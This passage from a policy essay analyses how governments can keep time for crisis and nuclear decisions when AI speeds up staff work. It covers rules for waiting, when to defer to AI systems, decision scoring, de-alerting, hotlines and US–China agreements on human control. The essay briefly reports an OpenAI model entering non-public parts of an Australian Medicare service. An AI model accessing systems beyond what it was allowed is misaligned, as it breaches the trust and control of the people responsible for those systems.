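| Authors | The naval planner and the official who approved the option, by name; any AI system they used and the exact request they gave it |
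| Assumptions | The convoy carries weapons; two ships can reach it within four hours; its escort will not fire first |
| Doing nothing | The convoy unloads, and stopping the weapons later could mean fighting in the city; a blockade of the port remains possible for several days |
| Outside challenge | A diplomat thinks the escort has orders to fire; the planners' reply, and what they changed |
| Leader's rehearsal | The date, what the leader chose and the reason they gave |
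| Expiry | In six months, or as soon as either ship leaves the region |

Naming a plan's authors gives the leader somebody to question and makes it easier to notice when the people who wrote the plan also want to use it. If software produced the draft, a named person still has to answer for it. The assumptions should be specific enough for an officer to check during the crisis. "The escort will not fire first" is more useful than "low risk of escalation", because a single intercepted message could prove it wrong. Planners should also record which numbers most affect the result, as the required chance of success did in SIOP-62.

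Doing nothing needs as much preparation as the other options. If it is listed only as "take no action" beside four detailed plans, it will look like a failure to decide. Planners should work out what would happen in the next hour, day and week if the government waited, which options would remain, and what new information it could expect to have by then. For nuclear war, this includes preparing alternatives to launching under attack.

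The challenger should come from outside the planning staff and be able to report directly to the leader. For highly secret plans, this could be an official from another department with the necessary clearance. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, did roughly this when he questioned the scale of destruction in SIOP-62. The plan took effect despite his criticism, so planners should have to answer each objection in writing before the leader approves the option.

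A rehearsal should make the leader choose an option. Staff could describe an ambiguous warning, answer the leader's questions, and then ask the leader to pick an option and explain what they expect to happen next. At least one exercise should have no suitable option on the list, so that the leader practises asking for something else. New leaders should rehearse soon after taking office, because their predecessor's rehearsals don't prepare them.

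An expiry date forces planners to check whether an option still works. With expiry dates, the General Staff would have had to tell the Kaiser in April 1913 that he could no longer send the whole army east. An expired option may still be better than nothing in an emergency, so the staff should keep it but mark it clearly as out of date and list what has changed since the last review.

The case for these steps rests on a few historical failures, and no experiment has shown that they would improve decisions. They also take time from leaders who have little to spare, so a staff should begin with the options that would be hardest to reverse.

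## Choosing which decisions AI may speed up

Few of the decisions a government makes in a crisis need as much care as one about using nuclear weapons. An operator who cuts an infected computer off from a ministry's network can reconnect it the same afternoon. If an AI system speeds up easily reversed decisions like this, the leader and advisers have more attention for the rest. Officials have to pick out these decisions beforehand, because almost everything seems urgent during a crisis.

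### When to wait

A leader should wait while the expected loss that more deliberation would avoid is greater than the cost of the delay:

wait if (chance of error now − chance of error later) × cost of an error > cost of delay

Suppose another day of deliberation would cut the chance of a wrong act from 20 to 8 per cent, but the delay would do 5 units of harm, measured however the government compares harms. If a wrong act would do 100 units of harm, the extra day prevents an expected 12, so the leader should wait. If a wrong act would do only 10, the extra day prevents an expected 1.2, so the leader should act now. Waiting and acting now are equally good when a wrong act would do about 42 units of harm.

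After the first day, the staff can apply the rule again. If a second day would only cut the chance of error from 8 to 5 per cent, it would prevent a loss of 3 but cause a loss of 5, and the leader should stop deliberating. But information often arrives all at once. If a satellite will photograph the site in two days and nothing useful will arrive before then, waiting one more day looks worthless, although waiting two might prevent much more loss than it causes. Staff should therefore compare several lengths of delay.

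Staff who cannot estimate these percentages in a crisis can instead ask how much the extra time would have to reduce the chance of error to justify the delay. If an error does 100 units of harm and a delay does 5, waiting is better when it lowers the chance of error by more than five percentage points. Officials who cannot agree on an exact figure may well agree on whether it is above or below five points.

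### Why irreversible choices deserve more time

Part of the reasoning behind this rule comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. They showed that a planner who ignores the chance to learn more will develop too readily, because development can't be undone, whereas preserved land can still be developed later. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

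Economists call the missing amount *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the delay gives decision-makers a chance to learn more.

Suppose a dam would be worth 50 if a government built it now and 44 if it built it next year. The valley the dam would flood is equally likely to be worth 80 or nothing, and the government will learn which from a study within a year. Waiting is the best choice, because the government can then keep the valley if it is worth 80 and build the dam if it is not, for an average of (80 + 44) / 2, or 62. Building now would yield 50, and preserving the valley for good would yield 40 on average. Without the study, the most the government could get after waiting would be 44, so the chance to learn is worth 18.

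If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it would do better to build at once. It would end up with 80 or 50, an average of 65, and would gain nothing by waiting. A leader can therefore make a reversible decision quickly even when quite unsure about it.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects this idea with later work on business investment, where a firm also has reason to wait before committing money it cannot get back. The analogy with a crisis is less exact because an opponent, unlike a valley, can use the delay to prepare, as the Soviet crews in Cuba did in October 1962. The economists also assume that waiting brings information, but a week's delay may reveal nothing about what a secretive ruler intends.

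### When a leader should simply follow the system

Besides deciding now or waiting, a leader can adopt the AI system's recommendation. If the system is more accurate than a hurried leader, as the AI in Swaroop's alien experiment was more accurate than hurried volunteers, deferring to it may be the right policy. A leader who insists on their own judgement will then usually make worse decisions, and other people will suffer the consequences.

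Suppose the leader in the first example has a system that is wrong 12 per cent of the time. The expected losses would be:

| | An error costs 100 | An error costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides alone now | 20 | 40 |
| Leader adopts the recommendation now | 12 | 24 |
| Leader waits a day, then decides | 8 + 5 = 13 | 16 + 5 = 21 |

If an error means a loss of 100, the leader should follow the system rather than wait. A good system makes waiting less worthwhile, raising the loss above which waiting is better from about 42 to 125. Even above 125, a leader who has to decide at once should still follow the system. The objection is therefore sound, provided that the 12 per cent applies to the case at hand, that all errors are about equally serious and that people agree on what counts as an error. These conditions often do not hold in the gravest decisions.

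An error rate is an average over the cases on which somebody tested the system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions, and advice on strategy could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in a new kind of case the system is wrong half the time and the hurried leader 30 per cent of the time. If *q* is the chance that the present case is of the new kind, the two error rates are:

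system: 0.12 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q*

leader: 0.20 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q*

The leader does better than the system once *q*, the probability that the case is new, is above about 0.29. A leader who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the case is new therefore has enough reason to overrule the system. But the leader also does worse on new cases, and if novelty worsened both their judgments equally, it would be no reason to overrule the system.

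Accuracy is also a poor guide when one kind of error is far worse than the others. A hypothetical warning system catches 99 per cent of real missile attacks and raises a false alarm in one watch out of 100,000. If a real attack comes in one watch out of a million, the system is right in more than 99.99 per cent of watches, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false. This matters because a president would consider launching only after an alarm.

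A second, independent sensor changes this greatly. If it also catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in a thousand, an alarm from both is genuine about 99 times in 100. These figures are invented, but they show how much a second check can help, and why a leader would be wrong to rely on the first system's excellent record alone.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that using AI to detect missile launches may not give leaders the extra time its supporters hope for. They reason that high accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare false alarm, so people must still check each warning, and the check may take as long as the AI saved. If software cut assessment from four minutes to one but officers needed three minutes to verify its answer, the president would gain no time. The president might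 still get a more reliable warning, which would be a good reason to buy the software.

Finally, an accurate forecast cannot settle a dispute about the goal. Suppose a system correctly predicts that an air strike would kill 50 civilians and remove a 30 per cent chance of losing a town. The strike is worthwhile if holding the town is worth more than about 167 lives (50 ÷ 0.3). If one minister puts the figure at 100 and another at 300, they will disagree about the strike even though they accept the same forecast. A recommendation from the system would only hide which figure it had used. The leader can rely on the system for the forecast but still has to decide how much holding the town is worth.

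### Scoring a decision

In peacetime, officials can sort decisions by scoring how urgent and reversible they are and how well the AI system has been tested on that kind of case. Words such as "urgent" mean different things to a general and a finance minister, so the scores need definitions based on facts both can look up. The cut-offs below are conventions, and a government could choose others as long as it did so before the crisis.

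| | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Urgency** | The low estimate of deliberation time, counted to a physical or opponent's deadline and never to a self-imposed one |
| Minutes | Under an hour |
| Hours | From an hour to a day |
| Days | More than a day |
| **Reversibility** | What would follow if the action turned out to be a mistake |
| Full | The government could restore the earlier situation within a week by its own order, and the mistake would probably kill nobody |
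| Partial | Restoring it would take up to a year, or need another party's cooperation, but the mistake would probably kill few people or none |
| None | The mistake would probably kill many people, kill people directly by force, or destroy something the government could not restore within a year |
| **Testing** | Cases of the same kind that the system had not seen, with known right answers, chosen by somebody other than the developer |
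| Strong | At least 300 cases, with an error rate below a limit the responsible minister has set |
| Weak | Some cases, but too few or with too many errors |
| None | No such cases |

The number 300 comes from a rule of thumb in statistics. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*. Three hundred tests without a serious error therefore support a rate below 1 per cent, which is good enough for disconnecting computers. This kind of testing is impractical for nuclear warnings, because even a limit of one in 100,000 would require 300,000 realistic tests without a serious error.

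"The same kind" also needs a definition. The testers should list the conditions their cases covered, such as the types of weapon, the weather and the opponent. If the present case falls outside the list on any point, the testing score drops by one level. An official can then recognize a novel case by checking the list, without having to sense that something is odd.

Two officials from different departments should independently score each decision. Where they disagree, the more cautious score stands until they find out why. If they keep disagreeing, the definitions are probably at fault.

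With the scores in hand, they can go through these steps in order and stop at the first that applies:

1. If ministers would disagree about the choice even with a perfect forecast, or the testing score is "none", the decision stays with whoever would make it without the system. The system may supply facts and options.
2. If the reversibility score is "none", the leader judges the case and applies the waiting rule. A commander does so if there is no time to reach the leader. The exception is a strongly tested system when only minutes remain and failing to act would also kill people. It may then act by itself, within limits the leader has approved in advance.
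3. If a mistake is fully reversible, the testing is strong and only minutes remain, the system may act by itself and report what it did.
4. In all other cases, a named official may adopt the recommendation after checking the main facts behind it.

### Ten decisions

The scores here are examples. A real government would have to replace the testing scores with results for its own systems.

| Decision | Urgency | Reversibility | Testing | Who decides |
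|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut an infected computer off from the network | Minutes | Full | Strong | System |
| Intercept a missile over closed airspace | Minutes | Full | Strong | System |
| Intercept a missile where friendly aircraft are flying | Minutes | None | Weak | Commander |
| Close airspace to civilian flights | Minutes | Full | Weak | Named official |
| Evacuate a coast before a storm | Hours | Partial | Strong | Named official |
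| Impose sanctions | Days | Partial | None | Leader |
| Mobilise reserves | Days | Partial | None | Leader |
| Disable a foreign network in reply to a cyberattack | Days | None | None | Leader |
| Launch a conventional retaliatory strike | Days | None | None | Leader |
| Use nuclear weapons | Minutes to days | None | None | Leader |

Missile interception appears twice because its score depends on whether friendly aircraft are nearby. A mistaken interception over closed airspace only wastes a missile, but near friendly aircraft it can kill their crews, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. A government can therefore make a fast decision safer by changing the circumstances, and closing the airspace early may improve safety more than another year of work on the software.

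Cyber defence also involves two kinds of decision. Isolating a computer is easy to undo, but isolating a hospital's network would need a different score because a few hours without it could kill patients. Attacking a foreign network in return is a decision about another country. Investigators may need days to establish who was responsible for the original attack, and the damage from a counterattack can spread to unintended targets.

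AI advice on storm evacuations can be tested well in part, because forecasters make many predictions and soon learn how each turned out. But these tests cover the forecast, not the order to leave. A system with an excellent record of predicting storm paths may have no basis for estimating how many people will refuse to go, so the official should ask whether its recommendation rests on the storm forecast or on such an estimate.

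Leaders have enough time to decide on sanctions without deferring to AI. A government can lift sanctions by its own order, but the trade they interrupted may not return, and lifting them may look like weakness. Ministers are also likely to disagree about whether sanctions should change a rival's behaviour or punish it. An AI system could still save weeks of work by tracing which companies the sanctions would affect.

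For nuclear use, the urgency ranges from minutes to days, depending on the option. Only launch under attack has to happen within minutes. Simulated decisions to use nuclear weapons have no agreed right answers, so the testing score will stay at "none" for as long as the world avoids real ones. The shortage of time is a reason to give up launch under attack rather than to trust the system more.

### Hard cases

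Some steps are easy to undo but may provoke a reply that cannot be undone. A government can call up its reserves on Monday and send them home on Friday, but by then a neighbouring country may have attacked because it expected to be attacked first. If the call-up does 2 units of harm and has a 5 per cent chance of provoking a war that does 1,000, the expected harm is 52 units, 50 of them from the war. Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 could in principle have been reversed, but it cut short the diplomacy that might have avoided the war.

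Officials should therefore score an action's reversibility together with that of the replies it might provoke. To keep the scoring consistent, they could ask specialists on the opponent to list every reply with at least a one-in-twenty chance, then use the least reversible one. Mobilising reserves against a nervous neighbour would then drop from "partial" to "none". Closing airspace might drop too, if the opponent would see it as preparation for a strike. However, almost anything a nuclear power does could score "none" if the specialists are pessimistic enough. The one-in-twenty threshold is meant to limit this by excluding less likely replies, although the specialists can only guess at the probabilities.

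Inaction can be irreversible too. Once the convoy has unloaded or the flood has reached the houses, leaders no longer have the choice they had earlier. Suppose a town has a 30 per cent chance of flooding. Evacuating now means a loss of 50 units. If the mayor waits six hours, the forecast will be certain, but a late evacuation will add a loss of 500 units in deaths and damage. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × (50 + 500), or 165 units. The mayor should evacuate the town now, even though the evacuation will prove unnecessary seven times out of ten.

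The economists' argument for delay does not apply here in its usual form, because doing nothing also destroys an option, just as building the dam did. So the officials should give "do nothing until the deadline" its own reversibility score. If both acting and waiting score "none", the leader cannot choose between them by reversibility and has to go back to comparing expected losses. An AI system can help by showing the consequences of both. It becomes dangerous if it treats inaction as the safe default, or if its designers rewarded it for catching threats but not for avoiding false alarms.

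### Rules that keep decisions with people

Governments have already reserved a few decisions for humans, mostly nuclear ones. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that this was the first time the two countries had made the statement.

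The statement is a sentence in a meeting summary, and neither country signed a treaty. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning that prompts the decision or the list of options a president chooses from, so either country could delegate both to an AI system without violating the statement. Stokes (2025), of CNAS, notes that France and the United Kingdom have made similar statements, and proposes bringing in other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify the commitment.

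US policy goes a little further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and briefing that come before the decision. But a later administration can rewrite such a document. In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but it attached no penalty. An essay published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) recommended making a human in the loop a requirement of federal law.

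The rules are looser for non-nuclear weapons. CNAS (2022) noted that nuclear command systems in the United States and China still required a human decision, but shipboard defence systems that might be involved in a naval clash did not. By the scoring above, this difference is partly justified, because a ship under missile attack has only seconds to respond and its crew could die if it doesn't. The difference is harder to justify in peacetime when a rival's aircraft are nearby, because a mistaken interception could start the war that the nuclear rules are meant to contain.

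Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight written results, including a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of them reserves military decisions for humans. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes a statement from a Chinese summary of the visit that AI "must be kept under human control", but stresses that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan sees them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control.

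The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

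The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"), but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would cover a ship's defences. Neither requires the human to make the decision, and the first describes the decision as the AI's. He was speaking in a television interview, so his exact words may not deserve much weight, but for now they are the fullest public description of the agreement.

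Decisions under human control can still be made very quickly. A president who orders a nuclear launch after a 30-second briefing satisfies the Lima statement, and US law does not require the president to consult anybody first. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous Israeli source who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports about Lavender, but whether or not the reports are accurate, a rule that requires only a person's approval would allow this practice.

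Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of shortage *induced*, because it comes from commanders who expect people to keep up with the machine. The same press investigations described reviewers who felt judged by how many targets they produced. Commanders can remove an induced shortage by changing how they staff and reward the work. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve a hundred in 33 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the same hundred would take 33 hours of work, a little more than four officers can do in an eight-hour shift.

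## Making more time for the decisions that need it

Better staffing fixes only the time shortages that commanders create for their own people. Time can also be short because of how a country has built its forces, how slowly it hears from its opponent, who has to agree to an order, and how long staff take to prepare a briefing. Governments have tried to gain time in each of these areas, mostly before anyone thought of consulting an AI system.

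### Weapons that can wait

An attacker cannot reliably find submarines at sea, so a country that relies on them to retaliate does not have to decide whether to fire while incoming missiles are in the air. Britain has gone furthest in this direction. It keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and since 1998 its governments have said that the boat on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire.

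The main objection is that the submarines might not stay hidden. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that widespread sensors, precise conventional weapons and AI that processes intelligence may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. A government that expected to lose its submarines this way would again have only minutes to decide.

A president can also keep the silo missiles and give up launch under attack. That option grew out of worries about Soviet submarines. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, part of which the National Security Archive has published, suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to submarine missiles that could stop the silo missiles from launching. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote launch under attack into the war plan. The Future of Life Institute points out that no US doctrine requires a president to use it.

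The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that time pressure could lead a president to fail to respond to a real attack or to respond to a false warning. It proposes "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. The order could, for example, take effect only after sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions. The president would still have only minutes to give the order, but it would not be carried out if the warning was false. A president who waited until after impact to give an order would have much longer to decide. Both options require communications that survive the attack and a successor who can take over if the president is killed.

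Writers in War on the Rocks have also called for a decide-under-attack posture. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply there to a proposal by Montoya and Kemp, concedes that an attacker would struggle to destroy the land-based missiles in a first strike. But it argues that the United States could prove it had given up the launch-on-attack option only by taking the missiles off alert, and that doing so would be dangerous while China is expanding its arsenal. The president can gain time without proving anything, however. If the president has privately decided to wait, a false alarm is less likely to end in war, even if Russia and China still believe that the United States would launch on warning.

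### Taking missiles off alert

*De-alerting* makes a quick launch physically impossible. Technicians might store the warheads apart from the missiles, or remove a part that a missile needs. This adds hours to weeks to the time needed for a launch, depending on what they remove. Unlike a president's private resolution to wait, de-alerting also protects against unauthorised launches.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the US strategic bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, covering about 500 Soviet missiles. This is the best evidence that one side can act first without an agreement and have the other follow, though it happened as the Cold War was ending and neither leader expected an attack.

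Opponents mostly object that de-alerting would be dangerous in a crisis, because each side would want its missiles back on alert and would fear that the other might finish first and strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* quotes the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which rejected lower alert rates for this reason. But it also reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, and his co-authors found that the United States and Russia could significantly reduce alert levels without making a crisis less stable. The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls the re-alerting race a myth.

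Whether it is a myth depends on what would survive a strike. Suppose a country has 400 silo missiles, each with one warhead and all off alert, and an opponent that re-alerts first can destroy 90 per cent of them.

| The country's forces | Warheads left if nobody strikes | Warheads left after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in silos, 300 on hidden submarines | 700 | 340 |
| 400 in silos, none at sea | 400 | 40 |

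An opponent would gain little by winning the race against the first country, because 340 warheads would still destroy the opponent. It might think winning was worth the risk against the second country. The objection is therefore weak for a country with plenty of hidden submarines and strong for one whose weapons are few or easy to find, so a country should make sure it has survivable forces before it takes its other weapons off alert.

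The submarines remove most of the reason to race, but frightened leaders might still race. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has analyzed a hypothetical race between a red and a blue side and described a way to lower alert levels in phases. Phases help because each side can check the other's progress, and a government that loses confidence halfway has less to reverse.

The disagreement persists partly because one camp mainly fears that somebody will start a war by mistake and the other mainly fears a deliberate attack, a distinction drawn in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*. The first camp wants more time before a launch is possible. The second would rather reduce mistakes with extra sensors, and it wants to keep the option of launching on warning because its members think this deters aggression, even though they would not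 want to use it. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, surveys both camps with the aim of giving nuclear leaders as much decision time as possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argues that tension between the United States and Russia makes high alert more dangerous, since a crisis adds time pressure and chances for misunderstanding. Those who mainly fear a deliberate attack would answer that deterrence matters most when tension is high.

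### Hotlines and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. They chose teletype over telephone because people misspeak and mishear on the phone, and because written text leaves time to think. The line left deadlines unchanged but cut transmission from hours to minutes, and it let a leader ask about an ambiguous event before reacting to it.

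Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, exchanging about twenty messages during the six-day war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line as intended, telling Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, what the aircraft were doing so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer. Nobody can say whether the war would have spread without the line.

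A hotline also works only if someone is willing to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A government may stay silent because it wants the other side to worry, or because its officials don't yet know what happened and have no permission to talk.

Nuclear risk reduction centres handle routine messages, so they depend less on a leader's mood. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set them up. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes today's American and Russian centres as a secure, round-the-clock link for messages about arms control agreements. Since 1988 the two countries have also promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range or submarine missiles. A warning crew that expects a test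 launch can identify it faster and may not need to alert the president.

A launch notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where their officers would have shared warning data, but they never opened it.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to judge what part the other government had played. Proposals from US and Chinese security experts include red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The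 Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

The US and Chinese governments have taken up a version of the last idea. In talks before the September 2026 summit, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel and the AI dialogue, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

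Little else about the channel is public so far. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". As of 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

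Al-Sayed sees the risk reduction centres as a useful model, but notes that when the United States reports a missile launch, the government owns the missile and knows about the launch beforehand. Private companies develop the most advanced AI models, and the US government has learned of some incidents only because a company reported them. In such cases, however fast a similar channel for AI incidents was, the government could not send a warning until the company had told it. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Al-Sayed therefore argues that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That may be too strong, because a government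 that has noticed an intrusion could still use the channel to ask about it.

### Requiring a second person, or a delay

The best-known procedural check is the two-person rule. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must act together to fire. The rule is meant to stop one officer from launching without authority, and it adds only seconds. It does not protect against a bad order, because the crew checks only that the order is authentic and the president needs nobody's agreement to give it.

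Requiring the president to consult an adviser would close part of that gap. The time this adds depends mostly on how quickly the adviser can be reached, and in a real missile attack that could take all the time available. The rule is therefore better suited to *first use* (using nuclear weapons before an enemy has), when no warheads are in the air and the president can usually spare an hour.

Several proposals apply only to the first use of nuclear weapons. A bill that members of Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2016 would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. In 2018, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a lighter requirement, under which the defense secretary would certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Getting these certifications might take minutes or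 hours, while the bill could require days of debate.

Critics say that the bill would intrude on the president's powers as commander-in-chief and make allies doubt American protection. If North Korea seemed about to launch, a debate in Congress would also reveal the plan. The lighter proposal avoids most of this, but the president appoints both officials and may have chosen them for loyalty. Still, the president would have to explain the order to two people, either of whom could refuse. A custom of asking the defense secretary would be weaker than a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists the fragility of norms among the problems with US launch authority.

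If the president, the defense secretary and the attorney general have all read the same AI system's recommendation, they may agree because they share that source. The extra signatures then delay the decision without adding much judgement.

A fixed waiting period is simpler, since the countries only have to agree to wait. In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, negotiated about thirty treaties in which each pair of countries promised not to go to war until a commission had investigated their dispute, which could take up to a year. Germany never signed one. The League of Nations later required its members to wait three months after a report by arbitrators or the League's Council before going to war. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 while the League was still considering the dispute between the two countries.

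Waiting periods have a poor record against governments that had already decided to fight. They should work better on a government that might change its mind, as Kennedy did in about sixty hours. A leader could order that no retaliatory strike begin within 24 hours of the cabinet's first discussion, unless waiting would cost lives. The exception is necessary, but it is also the rule's main weakness, because officials who want a strike can always argue that waiting would cost lives.

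### What stock exchanges have learned from trading halts

Stock exchanges have tested compulsory pauses and have precise records of what people did before and after them. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, or *circuit breakers*, after share prices fell by about a fifth in a single day in October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next morning.

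Falls past the first threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices did not reach the second threshold on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But prices ended three of the four days lower than at the moment of the halt, and nobody knows what would have happened without one. The exchanges were also judging their own rule. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) studied the Tel Aviv exchange during the 1987 crash and found that halts reduced the first day's losses but did not change where prices ended up.

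Halts can also speed up the behaviour they are meant to slow. A trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell before it does, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. On 27 October 1997, under an earlier version of the US rules, trading resumed after a half-hour halt, and prices fell so quickly that a second halt began 24 minutes later.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a system that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January prices fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes. After the pause, they fell another two percentage points in about two minutes, and the market closed. The regulator suspended the system that evening, four days after it took effect. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to do so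 immediately.

A crisis pause could fail in the same way. Suppose two countries agree to freeze troop movements for two days once either has called up 50,000 reservists. When one side reaches 45,000, both would have reason to move as many troops as they could before the freeze. Inside a government, a minister who wants a military strike may push for approval before a meeting that would start a 24-hour wait. Planners can reduce the incentive to rush by making the pause apply to orders already given but not yet carried out.

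The analogy is limited because no authority can make two hostile governments pause at the same time, as an exchange can with traders. When an exchange halts trading, every trader knows that the others have stopped, but a country that pauses has to consider that its opponent may not.

### Whether AI gives the time back

Supporters of AI in crisis management argue that it gives leaders more time to deliberate because software can collect and compare reports and draft the briefing faster. Trinkunas and Lin write that AI could help decision-makers identify the important signals in a crisis and choose actions better suited to calming it. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Herbert Lin co-wrote both pieces, and they are compatible because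 the same software can save leaders time or take up more of it.

Suppose a government has 60 minutes from an alarm until the last useful moment to act. Staff work takes 40 minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes 10:

60 − 40 − 10 = 10 minutes for deliberation

An AI system then cuts the staff work to 10 minutes:

60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes for deliberation

The leader gains the full 30 minutes only if the order still goes out at minute 50. If the leader decides 10 minutes after the briefing, as before, the order goes out at minute 20 and the leader has had no more time to deliberate. This could easily happen, because people expect a decision once a briefing is ready, and a leader who waits half an hour may look weak. The habit of deciding soon after the briefing made sense when the briefing came late.

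Staff can prevent this by setting the decision time as soon as the alarm arrives. They would tell the leader, "The order has to leave at minute 50, and nobody needs an answer before then." They also need to keep more staff work from filling the time before it. A system that can write one briefing in 10 minutes can write four in 40, and the leader might spend all the time gained reading them. Part of the time saved should go to checking the system's work. If that takes 12 minutes, the leader still gains 18.

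When the US used Maven in the Iran war, faster staff work coincided with a very high pace of strikes, which suggests that organisations tend to use the time they save to act faster. Commanders in a war have good reasons to want speed, so this does not prove that a president in a crisis would do the same. It does show that saved time does not automatically go to deliberation.

An opponent can make the same saving. In the example, suppose the 60 minutes end when the opponent acts, and that the opponent also needs 40 minutes of staff work. With the same software it could act at minute 30. The leader's deliberation time, in minutes, would then be:

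| | Opponent acts at minute 60 | Opponent acts at minute 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff work takes 40 minutes | 10 | −20 |
| Own staff work takes 10 minutes | 40 | 10 |

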